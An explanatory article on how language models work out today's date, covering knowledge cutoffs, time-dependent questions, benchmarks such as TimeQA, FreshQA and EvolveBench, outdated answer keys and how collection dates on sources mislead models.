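# How language models work out today's date before answering time-dependent questions

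## Why a language model does not know what day it is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with an interface around them. People ask them many questions whose answers depend on the date, such as who holds an office, which version of a program is the latest, how old someone is, or whether a deadline has passed. A model has no clock of its own, so it has to get the date from somewhere else.

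### How developers make a model, and what happens afterwards

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer collects a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. Every prediction error slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. By the end of training, the weights hold a good part of the facts in the text.

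That text comes from many different years. The training data may include both an encyclopedia article from 2012 and a news story from 2025, and many documents have no date. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, note that such a collection inevitably contains outdated and contradictory information. They call the result a chaotic sense of time, meaning that a model may have seen both the old fact and the new one with nothing to mark which to use.

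A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through post-training. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, people or automated checks score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Post-training mostly changes how the model responds and adds comparatively few facts. It also does not give the model a clock. People wrote the example answers at particular times, and an answer that was right when written stays in the training set after it becomes outdated.

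Once the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed. The developer can train it further, but that produces a new set of weights, usually under a new version number. People go on using the released model for months, and it learns nothing from what happens in that time.

A language model's knowledge is already out of date when the model is released. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the system prompts of its apps. A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes that model's first published prompt, dated 1 September, and gives the end of June 2026, two months earlier, as the end of its reliable knowledge.

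Why can a model not simply sense how much time has gone by? At each step it computes a set of probabilities:

P(next token | context, weights)

A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from its weights and its context, which is all the text it has at that moment, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. The current date is not a separate input, so the same weights and context give the same probabilities on a Monday in September and the following March. The two replies may still differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random, but the random draw does not depend on the date either. A reply can therefore follow the real date only if the context changes, so a person or a piece of software has to put the date in the context.

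The model can also get the date through a tool. It writes a request for a web search or a reading of the computer's clock, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

Anthropic's apps insert the date into the system prompt, in a slot labelled currentDateTime. But according to an older version of Anthropic's *system prompts* page, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model from their own software. So a model that has the date in the app can lack it in a program whose developer did not supply it.

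A date in the context may not be today's date. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 lists a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under an identifier that ends in 20251001. Those digits are part of the smaller model's name, and Fable 5.1 can infer from them at most that the conversation takes place no earlier than October 2025.

### Questions whose answers expire

A time-dependent question is one whose correct answer changes with the date it is asked about. Zhao and colleagues give the idea an exact form. Each question q has a record A(q), a list of entries (a, s, e), where the answer a is correct from the start date s to the end date e. The period from s to e is the answer's validity interval. The valid answers to q at time t are those whose validity interval contains t:

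V(q, t) = { a : (a, s, e) ∈ A(q) and s ≤ t ≤ e }

A reply is correct at time t if it belongs to this set. The set can have several members, as when two people run a company jointly, or it can be empty. For a question in the present tense, t is the current date, but for "Who was the chief executive in 2019?", t is in 2019 no matter when someone asks.

We can use the same notation to measure how time-dependent a question is by counting its different answer sets over some period. Zhao and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia tables, keeping only questions with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and still had 20,148 questions.

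The Claude models make a convenient example because Anthropic dates its documents. In the prompt of 1 September 2026, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as "the newest model in Anthropic's Claude 5 family". Ten weeks later, on 9 November, the company announced the successor in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its predecessor, Fable 5, has a prompt dated 9 June in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). Taking those dates as the boundaries, the question "Which is the newest Fable model?" has this record:

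| Date the question asks about | Valid answer |
|---|---|
| 9 June to 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 September to 8 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| From 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The valid answer is Fable 5.1 on 8 November and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, though neither the question nor the weights of any model that might have to answer it changed overnight. The last row has no end date, as is usual for a current answer. Unless a rule fixes the end date in advance, nobody can fill it in until the answer has expired.

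Small changes in a question's wording change the dates between which an answer is correct. Fable 5.1 stopped being a correct answer to "Which is the newest Claude model?" on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The sentence in the September prompt is about the Claude 5 family, and Opus 5.5 started a separate Claude 5.5 family, so the sentence was still true after that release. It became false on 9 November, provided that Fable 5.2 belongs to the older family, as its number suggests. "Which Fable model can the public use?" had no correct answer from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, because Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 to comply with US export controls.

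### Three failures that can look alike

Suppose someone asks on 20 November 2026 which Fable model is the newest and gets the reply "Fable 5.1". The reply is wrong, but the reader cannot tell why from the reply alone.

**The newer fact is missing.** Fable 5.1 is in this position if it has no search tool and nobody has updated its prompt. Its reliable knowledge ends in June, so it can learn of an announcement made in November only from new text, not by reasoning about the calendar. Reasoning can still establish that almost five months have passed about which the model has no information, so that the model adds a warning to its reply or, if it has a search tool, runs a search.

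Anthropic supplies such text by rewriting its prompts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the company publishes past and current versions for its consumer apps, though not for its coding tool Claude Code or its office-work tool Cowork. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions for the same model. The list of most recent models includes Fable 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 30 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The stated cutoff, the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data or reliable knowledge, is the end of May 2026 in both the October and November versions. The prompt updates therefore gave the model newer information about other models without changing its training.

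All three versions also carry a notice about the June suspension of Fable 5, which says that Claude knows about the events "only from this notice". The remedy is only as current as its last revision. If an operator kept the July text in place through November, the model would name Fable 5 based on a source that seemed reliable.

**The training data contains the newer fact, but the model answers from an older period.** The clearest early evidence comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and whose pretraining data ran to September 2022. Zhao and colleagues asked it their time-dependent questions without mentioning a date, then used word overlap to compare its answers with the correct ones for each year from 2000 to 2023. The answers matched best for 2019, about three years before the cutoff.

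The fine-tuning experiments suggest that Llama 2 had already learned some of the 2022 answers, so this is not just another case of missing facts. The researchers drew ten answers from the model for each candidate training question and favoured questions for which some of those answers were already correct for the target year. They kept the Wikipedia pages behind the test questions out of the training set, so the model could not learn the test answers there. After this training, still with no date in the prompt, Llama 2's score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% relative to its score before fine-tuning. Training of this kind teaches few new facts, so much of the gain must have come from knowledge the model already had but had not been using.

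Llama 2 was probably missing some facts as well. The fine-tuned models always did better on 2021 than on 2022, and Llama 2's training data covered only part of 2022. The researchers also suspect that recent years take up less of the training text than earlier ones. The three-year lag was found in a model that is now old, but the suspected shortage of text about recent years would affect any model whose training text includes events that people are still writing about.

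In this case, reasoning about the date can correct the answer. The simplest method tested added the phrase "as of year y, the answer is" to each question, along with five sample questions answered for that year. Models answered better with these additions than without them for both target years, 2021 and 2022. Fine-tuning worked even better, so naming the year recovers only part of what the model has stored.

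A model can have every relevant fact and still answer wrongly because its date assumption, the date it takes as current when it answers, is wrong. If a model assumes it is October 2026 and has the table of Fable models in its context, a correct lookup returns Fable 5.1. The same error affects questions that require no news. A person born on 1 March 1990 is 36 on 5 December 2026, but a model that assumes the year is still 2025 will subtract correctly and get 35.

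A model with no date to go on sometimes falls back on the period of its training data and gets the date wrong. A person can also cause the mistake by typing a date into the model's permanent instructions, where it is right for a day at most. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes one case, in which a newsletter writer asked the model to audit the writer's own standing instructions and it found a hardcoded date "telling every session the wrong day".

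A model can correct a wrong date by reasoning from other evidence in the context, such as a file saved last week or a search result newer than the supposed present. If it has no date, it can still estimate one and give a sensible range. It can't correct a false date that looks plausible if that date is the only evidence it has.

A rough way to separate the cases is to give the model the correct date and ask again. If the reply changes to Fable 5.2, the model had learned the fact, and the error came from either the date or the choice of period. If the reply stays at Fable 5.1, the next step is to add the November announcement to the context. A correct reply then suggests that the model either had not learned the fact or could not recall it when given only the date.

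### From the date to the answer

To avoid these errors, a model needs to work through a few steps before it answers. It first establishes the current date, reading it from the context or a tool if possible and estimating it if not. It then identifies the question date, which is the date the question asks about and may be today or years ago. Finally, it judges whether the fact may have changed between its latest information and the question date.

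Suppose again that Fable 5.1 is running on 20 November 2026, with its September prompt unchanged and a working date slot that gives the current date. A user asks, "Which is the newest Fable model?" The word "is" means the question is about that day. If the user had asked about October, Fable 5.1 would be the correct answer. For November, the latest information the model has is the prompt's description of Fable 5.1 as the newest model. That description is undated, but the model's knowledge ends in June and Fable 5 was the newest for only twelve weeks, so it is quite possible that Fable 5.1 has a successor. The model should therefore search if it can. If it cannot, it should name Fable 5.1 as the newest model it has information about and add that a later one may have come out.

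## Which date a question and its sources refer to

Before a model can look up a fact, it has to know which date the question is about. Some questions name the date, as in "Who was the chief executive in March 2019?" The model does not need the current date to answer these.

Other questions imply the date by mentioning something that happened then. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asks which basketball team Kobe Bryant played for while George W. Bush was US president. The model has to recall that Bush served from January 2001 to January 2009 and then find Bryant's team in those years. A mistake about Bush's dates carries over to the answer. The clue must fit only one period, so *EvolveBench* leaves out phrases like "when Donald Trump was the president", which fits two.

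The remaining questions use words such as "is", "latest", "yesterday" or "this season", which set the question date as the current date or a date relative to it. The answer therefore depends on what the model assumes today's date is. One remedy is to rewrite the question so that it names its date. The prompt in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) gives the current time to the second and tells the model to convert expressions such as "next Friday" into calendar dates before it uses any tool. Search queries can then specify which Friday the user meant.

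A single question can mix these forms. "Who was president when the current chief executive was born?" implies a date, but the model cannot find it without knowing who runs the company today.

Researchers usually call a named date explicit and an implied date implicit, though they do not all mean the same thing by "implicit". *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions about major events, in which half the questions count as implicit because they contain no time expression. Some older question sets have finer divisions. Two that appear in *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions* (2023) have separate classes for questions whose answer is a date and for questions with ordinals, such as "first" or "second".

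### What a benchmark score shows

A benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks contain time-dependent questions, but what their scores measure depends on whether the model is given the date. The first four described here, from 2021 to 2023, tested models that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, built TimeQA from questions that name a date. They kept a question only if changing the date could change the answer. That rule excluded a question about the "last" Harry Potter novel in 2007, because "last" identifies the book without the date. The model received the relevant Wikipedia page with each question, so it could answer without the current date or memorized facts. To work out which team LeBron James played for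 in 2007, it had to find "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)" on the page and infer that 2007 falls in that range.

In the easy version of TimeQA, the date in the question is the start or end of the period when an answer is true, so it probably appears on the page. In the hard version, the date falls somewhere between the two. The best model got about 60% right on the easy version and 45% on the hard one, where people got 87%. A high score shows that a model can compare a date in a question with dates in a text, but TimeQA doesn't test whether the model knows today's date.

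In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) add the time of asking to questions that had no date, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" They define the correct answer as the one that holds at that time. In each of the four datasets they sampled, at least 10% of the questions had answers that change over time.

The best system tested on SituatedQA, which could search a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021, answered 23% of the dated questions correctly. The researchers managed 57% on a sample. On questions whose answers do not depend on the date, the same kind of system fell from 44.2% to 28.8% when the researchers added an irrelevant date, and further training recovered only part of the loss. A SituatedQA score therefore measures how well a model uses a date it has been given, including whether it can ignore an irrelevant one.

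Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, asked about the actual present. Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes and accepted answers until the next batch appeared. Their prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the date of the question and the date of each retrieved news article.

RealTimeQA also tested GPT-3 with the dates removed. With search results in the prompt, GPT-3 got 69.3% right when both the question and the articles were dated and 65.9% when neither was. Without search results, adding the date lowered its score from 45.8% to 39.7%, perhaps because such recent dates were rare in its training data. These figures come from about 180 questions over six weeks, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The articles themselves had a larger effect. Over a full year, GPT-3 scored 66.5% with current news articles and 44.9% with none.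 A RealTimeQA score therefore mostly measures how well a system finds recent news.

Scores held up when the search ran within about a day of the questions being posted, but fell substantially when it ran later. A question about "this week" still refers to the week it was posted, but a search engine queried several days later returns newer articles.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) presents FreshQA, which also consists of questions about the present. Its 600 questions are divided into those whose answer never changes, those whose answer changes over several years, those whose answer changes within about a year, and those that rest on a false premise. The researchers ran all the models on 26 April 2023. Among the models tested without a search engine, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 had access to the current date.

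Under the stricter of two marking schemes, GPT-4 correctly answered 64.3% of questions whose answers never change, 4% of those whose answers change slowly and 12% of those whose answers change fast. With search results in the prompt, the figures rose to 94.4%, 77.6% and 59.2%. GPT-4 already had the date, so most of the improvement must have come from facts it had lacked. Low scores are harder to interpret for models without the date, because they may lack the fact or answer for the wrong year.

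A model can also answer a FreshQA question correctly by accident. When the researchers were writing, the latest winner of the Emmy award for best drama series was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020. A model whose knowledge ended in 2021 could give the correct answer based on the 2020 award.

Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, reversed the task by having the model date an event. For each of the more than 8,000 news events in their dataset, which covers 2018 to 2024, they put different dates before the headline, in the form "It is 13 April, 2022", and computed the probability of the whole sentence each time. The date that gave the highest probability counted as the model's answer. They tested the year first, then the month if the year was right, then the day if the month was right.

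The strongest model, Google's Gemma-2 27B, got the year right for 55.16% of events, where guessing would give about 14%. When the year was right, it got the month right 42.09% of the time, and when both were right, it got the day right 8.97% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.08% of events dated to the exact day. The probability covers the words of the date as well as the headline, so years that are common in the training text have an advantage regardless of the event.

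The score on that test measures how firmly a model's weights connect events to their dates, which a model needs to date a document. Because none of the dates in the test is the current date, the score does not show what the model would use as today's date.

In EvolveBench, by contrast, the model usually gets a date and has to use it. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models on ten tasks about people such as heads of state, company leaders and athletes. In the basic recall task, the prompt begins with "Today Date:" and a past date, then asks who currently holds a post. If the prompt gives 11 July 2007 as today's date, the correct answer for US president is George W. Bush. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, got 71.95% of these questions right, counting only replies that exactly matched the reference answer.

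Models scored lower when a question implied its dates than when it stated them. GPT-4o scored 79.67 when the question gave the start and end of a period and 75.00 when it identified the period by who was in office. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, the scores were 68.50 and 55.49. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, since scores fell much less for models that could recall when leaders had served.

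Another task tests whether a model replies "Unknown" when too much time has passed for it to answer reliably. The prompt gives today's date as 1 October 2050 and asks who holds a post. GPT-4o correctly replied "Unknown" 99.39% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3 8B did so only 2.03% of the time and almost always named someone.

GPT-4o had the highest average of the 15 models, 79.36, but that average covers only nine of the ten tasks. It leaves out GPT-4o's hardest task, on which it scored 44.72. In that task, the model has to count forward or back by a number of days and name who was in office then. With all ten tasks, the average is 75.89. Near-perfect scores for recognising impossible dates also raise the average, so 79.36 is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o names the right person for a given day. All 15 models are now old, and none of the ten tasks requires a model to work out the current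 date.

### Why answer keys go out of date

A benchmark's reference answers are correct on the day someone writes them. In the notation used earlier, a benchmark written on date b stores answers from V(q, b). If researchers run it on a later date t, they should mark answers to a question about the present against V(q, t). When the two sets differ, marking against the stored answers counts the old answer as right and the current one as wrong.

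SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. By 2025 the correct answer was India, and a model that said so lost the point. This example comes from Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, who checked five widely used benchmarks against current information from the web. They write y for the stored answer, y* for the current answer and ŷ for the model's reply. Over the time-dependent questions in a benchmark, they measured two shares:

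- Dataset Drift Score: the share of questions with y ≠ y*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate: the share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

By 19 July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' stored answers to time-dependent questions were out of date. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. Models with more recent knowledge tend to be wrongly marked down more often, so an old benchmark can make an improvement look smaller than it is.

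The size of the problem is uncertain. A program found the current answers, and people who checked a sample judged about 90% of its results accurate. The 64% mismatch comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Even random answers would agree with the stored ones about half the time, so the figure probably includes errors in the checking as well as real changes.

Kasai and colleagues avoided the problem by taking new questions from the news quizzes every week. Vu and colleagues committed to updating their answers regularly. They recorded an expected review date for each question and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. Fixing the question date takes less work. One EvolveBench task states that today is 1 January 2025, so the answers for that day stay correct whenever someone runs the test. But such a test gradually becomes one about history rather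 than recent facts.

### Several dates on the same source

A model that looks up an answer has to interpret the dates of its sources as well as the date of the question. Texts from the wrong period easily mislead models. In another EvolveBench task, the prompt gives a past date as today's and adds a paragraph about the person who holds the post now. The paragraph is accurate but too recent for the question. Adding it lowered GPT-4o's score from 71.95 to 57.32 and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 47.76 to 9.96.

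Dates inside the paragraph helped somewhat. When the researchers removed them, GPT-4o repeated the paragraph's answer in 39.6% of its replies, up from 14.6%. But a web page has several dates that mean different things, so giving a model as many dates as possible may not be as sensible as this result suggests.

A page's revision date is when its text took its present form, and its collection date is when a program fetched it. If a program fetches a 2024 version of a page in 2026, the text is still from 2024. The fact itself may have changed before either date, since an editor may update a page weeks after the event. A statement with an old revision date may still be true, because the fact may have stayed the same since.

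In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish these dates. They gave each model two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a collection date. They then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else.

Their example is the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. The question is "Which team does Jordan Harris (ice hockey) play for?", and a separate line gives the requested time as 16 July 2025. The prompt contains these two sources:

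| | Older revision | Newer revision |
|---|---|---|
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection dates before the swap | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection dates after the swap | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The word "does" would normally refer to the present, but the requested time makes this question about 16 July 2025. Both revisions existed by then, but the newer one was eight days old and the older one almost a year old, so the answer is the Boston Bruins. The newer revision also lists Columbus among Harris's former teams. For a question about 1 September 2024, the answer would be Columbus, because only the older revision existed then.

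This reasoning doesn't use the collection dates. According to the prompt, these are the dates on which the snapshots were fetched, and a fetch can come after a revision. A model that interpreted the dates correctly would give the same answer before and after the swap.

The researchers ran the test on 595 pages with five open-weight models. Accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower when the older revision had the collection date that matched the question than when the newer revision had it. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, since exact matches with it rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points.

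In the main test, the matching collection date was also the earlier of the two, so models may simply have preferred the source with the earlier date. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on 497 pages using the question date and the day before, which made the matching date the later one. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points when the older revision had the matching date.

The losses remained at 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question date was in words, such as "January 16, 2025", and the collection dates were in figures, so the models were not simply matching identical strings of digits. The losses also occurred when the models could not rely on memories of real people and teams. With 128 records about invented companies and organisations, accuracy fell by more than 92 points in every model, although the models got at least 96.9% right when the prompt had no collection dates.

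Oh and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by changing the prompt. On a separate set of 128 Wikipedia pages, they told the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions. The losses were 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 with the original prompt. In another prompt, they explained that both texts were archived revisions and that fetching an old revision later does not update it. The losses with that prompt were 42.2 to 57.8 points.

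Letting a model think before answering helped in some cases. Thinking here means that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final reply. The researchers compared Qwen3.5-35B with thinking on and off, under the same sampling settings, and tested four other models that reason before they answer. All the figures below are for the same 128 pages:

| Model | Accuracy when the newer revision matches | Loss when the older revision matches |
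|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking off | 59.6% | 30.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, thinking on | 72.1% | 11.1 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.1% | 13.1 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 65.2% | 51.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 67.6% | 1.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high effort | 74.6% | 0.4 points |

Only the Qwen comparison isolates the effect of reasoning before answering, and in that comparison reasoning removed almost two thirds of the loss. Reasoning alone is clearly not enough, because NVIDIA's Nemotron also reasons before answering and did as badly as the worst models that do not.

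The losses for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are too small to distinguish from zero, and they stayed small when the researchers lowered the models' reasoning effort. Both models were relying on the texts, since without them, at high effort, GPT-6 Astra got 21.9% right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 7.8%. On the invented records, however, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at low effort. Most of that loss came from replies that were longer than the reference answer or mentioned both answers, and only one reply in 256 gave the outdated answer alone. Because both models always reason to some degree, the experiment cannot show whether reasoning or something else about them prevents the error.

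The large losses occurred when the collection dates were within days of the question date. Swapping dates that were months later than the question had little effect. Live search often produces dates close to the question date. If someone asks about today and a program fetches pages today, the two dates are the same. The researchers describe a case in which a program fetches an old copy of a page today and also has a newer version that it saved yesterday, so the older text has the date that matches the question. But they assigned the dates themselves, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

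Real collection dates can also lower accuracy. The researchers had downloaded both revisions of each of the 128 pages on 11 October 2026, at least 178 days after the question dates. Showing the five open-weight models that date for both revisions lowered their accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points, and the drop was statistically reliable in three of them. Some of the drop may come from the extra fields rather than the date, since filling them with "unknown" also lowered accuracy.

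An operator who does not need collection dates can leave them out of the prompt. A program can also choose the revision before any text reaches the model, by discarding every version later than the question date and keeping the most recent of the rest. For questions about the earlier date, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both revisions without collection dates. The program needs the question date and a way to identify the texts as versions of the same page. It can also discard useful information, such as a 2025 revision that corrects a mistake about 2024.

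## Where a model's knowledge ends

To judge whether a fact may have changed, a model needs to know how recent its information is. Developers often publish a cutoff date, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that coverage of some subjects stops at January 2025. Some developers give no date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models and could find no stated cutoff for the four from Alibaba's Qwen family.

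The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a source or subject. One model has many effective cutoffs, because its training text on tax law may be older than that on football. Li and colleagues asked models about financial facts from each month. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell for later months until March 2026 on questions about market prices, and until June 2026 on questions about industries and supply chains. The decline ended two months later for English questions about the US market than for Chinese questions about the Chinese market.

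### Dating a model's knowledge of one source

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. Their method works because a model predicts a text better if its training data included something very similar. Wikipedia suits the method because it keeps the old versions of its pages.

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and download the version of each page that was current in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
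2. Give the model the first 512 tokens of each version and compute its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts them.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and average the rest.
4. Rescale the averages so that the lowest month is 0 and the highest is 1. The lowest month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

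PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a football club changed its manager in May 2019, a model trained mostly on older versions of the club's page will assign the new name a low probability, so its perplexity will be higher on versions written after the change.

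The method worked as expected on Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, three early open models. Their training data, the Pile, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on versions from that month. RedPajama, another open model, had a copy from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

RedPajama may still contain many facts from after 2019, because the lowest point on the curve marks the version of Wikipedia the model predicts best, not the last date it has information about. The curve is often quite flat around that point, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the effective cutoff as a range of dates.

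News articles rarely change after publication, so the researchers instead looked for the month when perplexity starts to rise. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends.

### Why the best-fitting date can be years too early

To find out why RedPajama fits 2019, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of several open models, almost four trillion tokens in all, for copies of the Wikipedia pages. They matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled.

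**New web crawls contain old pages.** Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly downloads large parts of the web. A 2023 crawl contains versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Leaving out Wikipedia's own site does not solve the problem, because other sites have copied its pages. The developers of the Falcon models excluded the site from one dataset, but a model trained only on that dataset still fitted the Wikipedia of January 2020.

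**Developers fail to remove many duplicates.** Their programs for finding repeated text can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. They can miss exact copies too. RedPajama's crawl data contained one version of the Wikipedia article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times. Each extra copy gives an old version more weight in training, while the official copy of Wikipedia usually contains each page only once.

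The Pile's developers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without these repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This is good evidence that the number of copies matters, since the two models otherwise had much the same training data.

The researchers could check these causes only where developers had published the training data. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) makes this point about Olmo, its own open model. For closed models, the same test can give a date but can't confirm the reason for it. The models Cheng and colleagues tested are also old now, and developers may since have become better at removing outdated copies.

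### Locating the cutoff with dated questions

Measuring perplexity requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models questions about the news. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from stories published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of a scheduled festival.

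The researchers told each model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the reference. The researchers then put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that finds changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. The algorithm does not need the number of changepoints in advance, so it can find several for one model.

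They tested 35 models, and 22 of them had two or more changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, is a good example:

| Period of the events | Average score (0–2) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model had a first training phase with data up to early 2023 and then received a smaller amount of newer text. But 13 models from nine developers have a changepoint in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training phase on data up to the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on the same web data. The early changepoints are therefore weak evidence about how any particular company trained its model.

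Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even when it knows the answers. Its score then starts to fall for events that happened before its knowledge ends.

Li and colleagues made newer measurements with FinCutBench, which has 200 four-option multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models had to answer without searching. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's financial knowledge.

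| Model | Stated end of knowledge | Stated end of training data | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Some data collected by 6 August 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | Not given | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Not given | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |

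OpenAI's stated cutoffs look two to four months too early, though this depends partly on how a cutoff is defined. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall in November 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, so the stated date is in the middle of the decline. No single date describes such a model's knowledge well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff. It treats the release date as the only firm limit, except when someone later adds news to the system prompt.

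Methods based on questions also depend on who writes the questions. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no drop after their cutoffs on questions that a language model generated from scientific papers. The drop appeared with fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A flat curve may therefore mean that models can answer the questions by reasoning. Language models also drafted the LLMLagBench questions and about a third of those in FinCutBench, but both sets show clear drops.

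### Why models tend to put their own cutoff too early

Pęzik and colleagues also recorded the cutoff date each model gave when asked. Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer and six gave the same month. Grok-4, whose published cutoff is November 2024, gave a date in late 2023.

One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. Let f(k) be the amount of text that appears about an event k months after it happens. If the training data ends in month C, the amount it contains about an event in month m is

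f(0) + f(1) + … + f(C − m)

For an event in the last month before the cutoff, the training data includes only the documents written that month. Suppose, for illustration, that an event produces 100 documents in its first month and 10 in every later month. The training data will then contain 340 documents about an event from two years before the cutoff, but only 100 about one from the final month. A model that estimates its cutoff from how much it recalls about each period may therefore leave out the final months, which have less coverage.

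Some evidence supports the first part of this explanation. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes a collection of disaster reports in which only 67 dated documents are from before 2000, although 778 of the events extracted from it are. Later reports use old disasters as case studies. The collection is specialised, and more than a third of its documents have no publication year, so it shows the pattern but not how strong it is on the web as a whole.

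The Claude Haiku models provide more direct evidence that knowledge thins out before the training data ends. Haiku 5.5's accuracy on FinCutBench began to decline in October 2025, eight months before its training data ended. Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although its training data continued until July. The exact month is uncertain for Haiku 4.5, but when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most estimates were between July 2024 and April 2025, still before its training data ended. These results cover only finance, and they measure what the models can answer rather than how much text the models saw.

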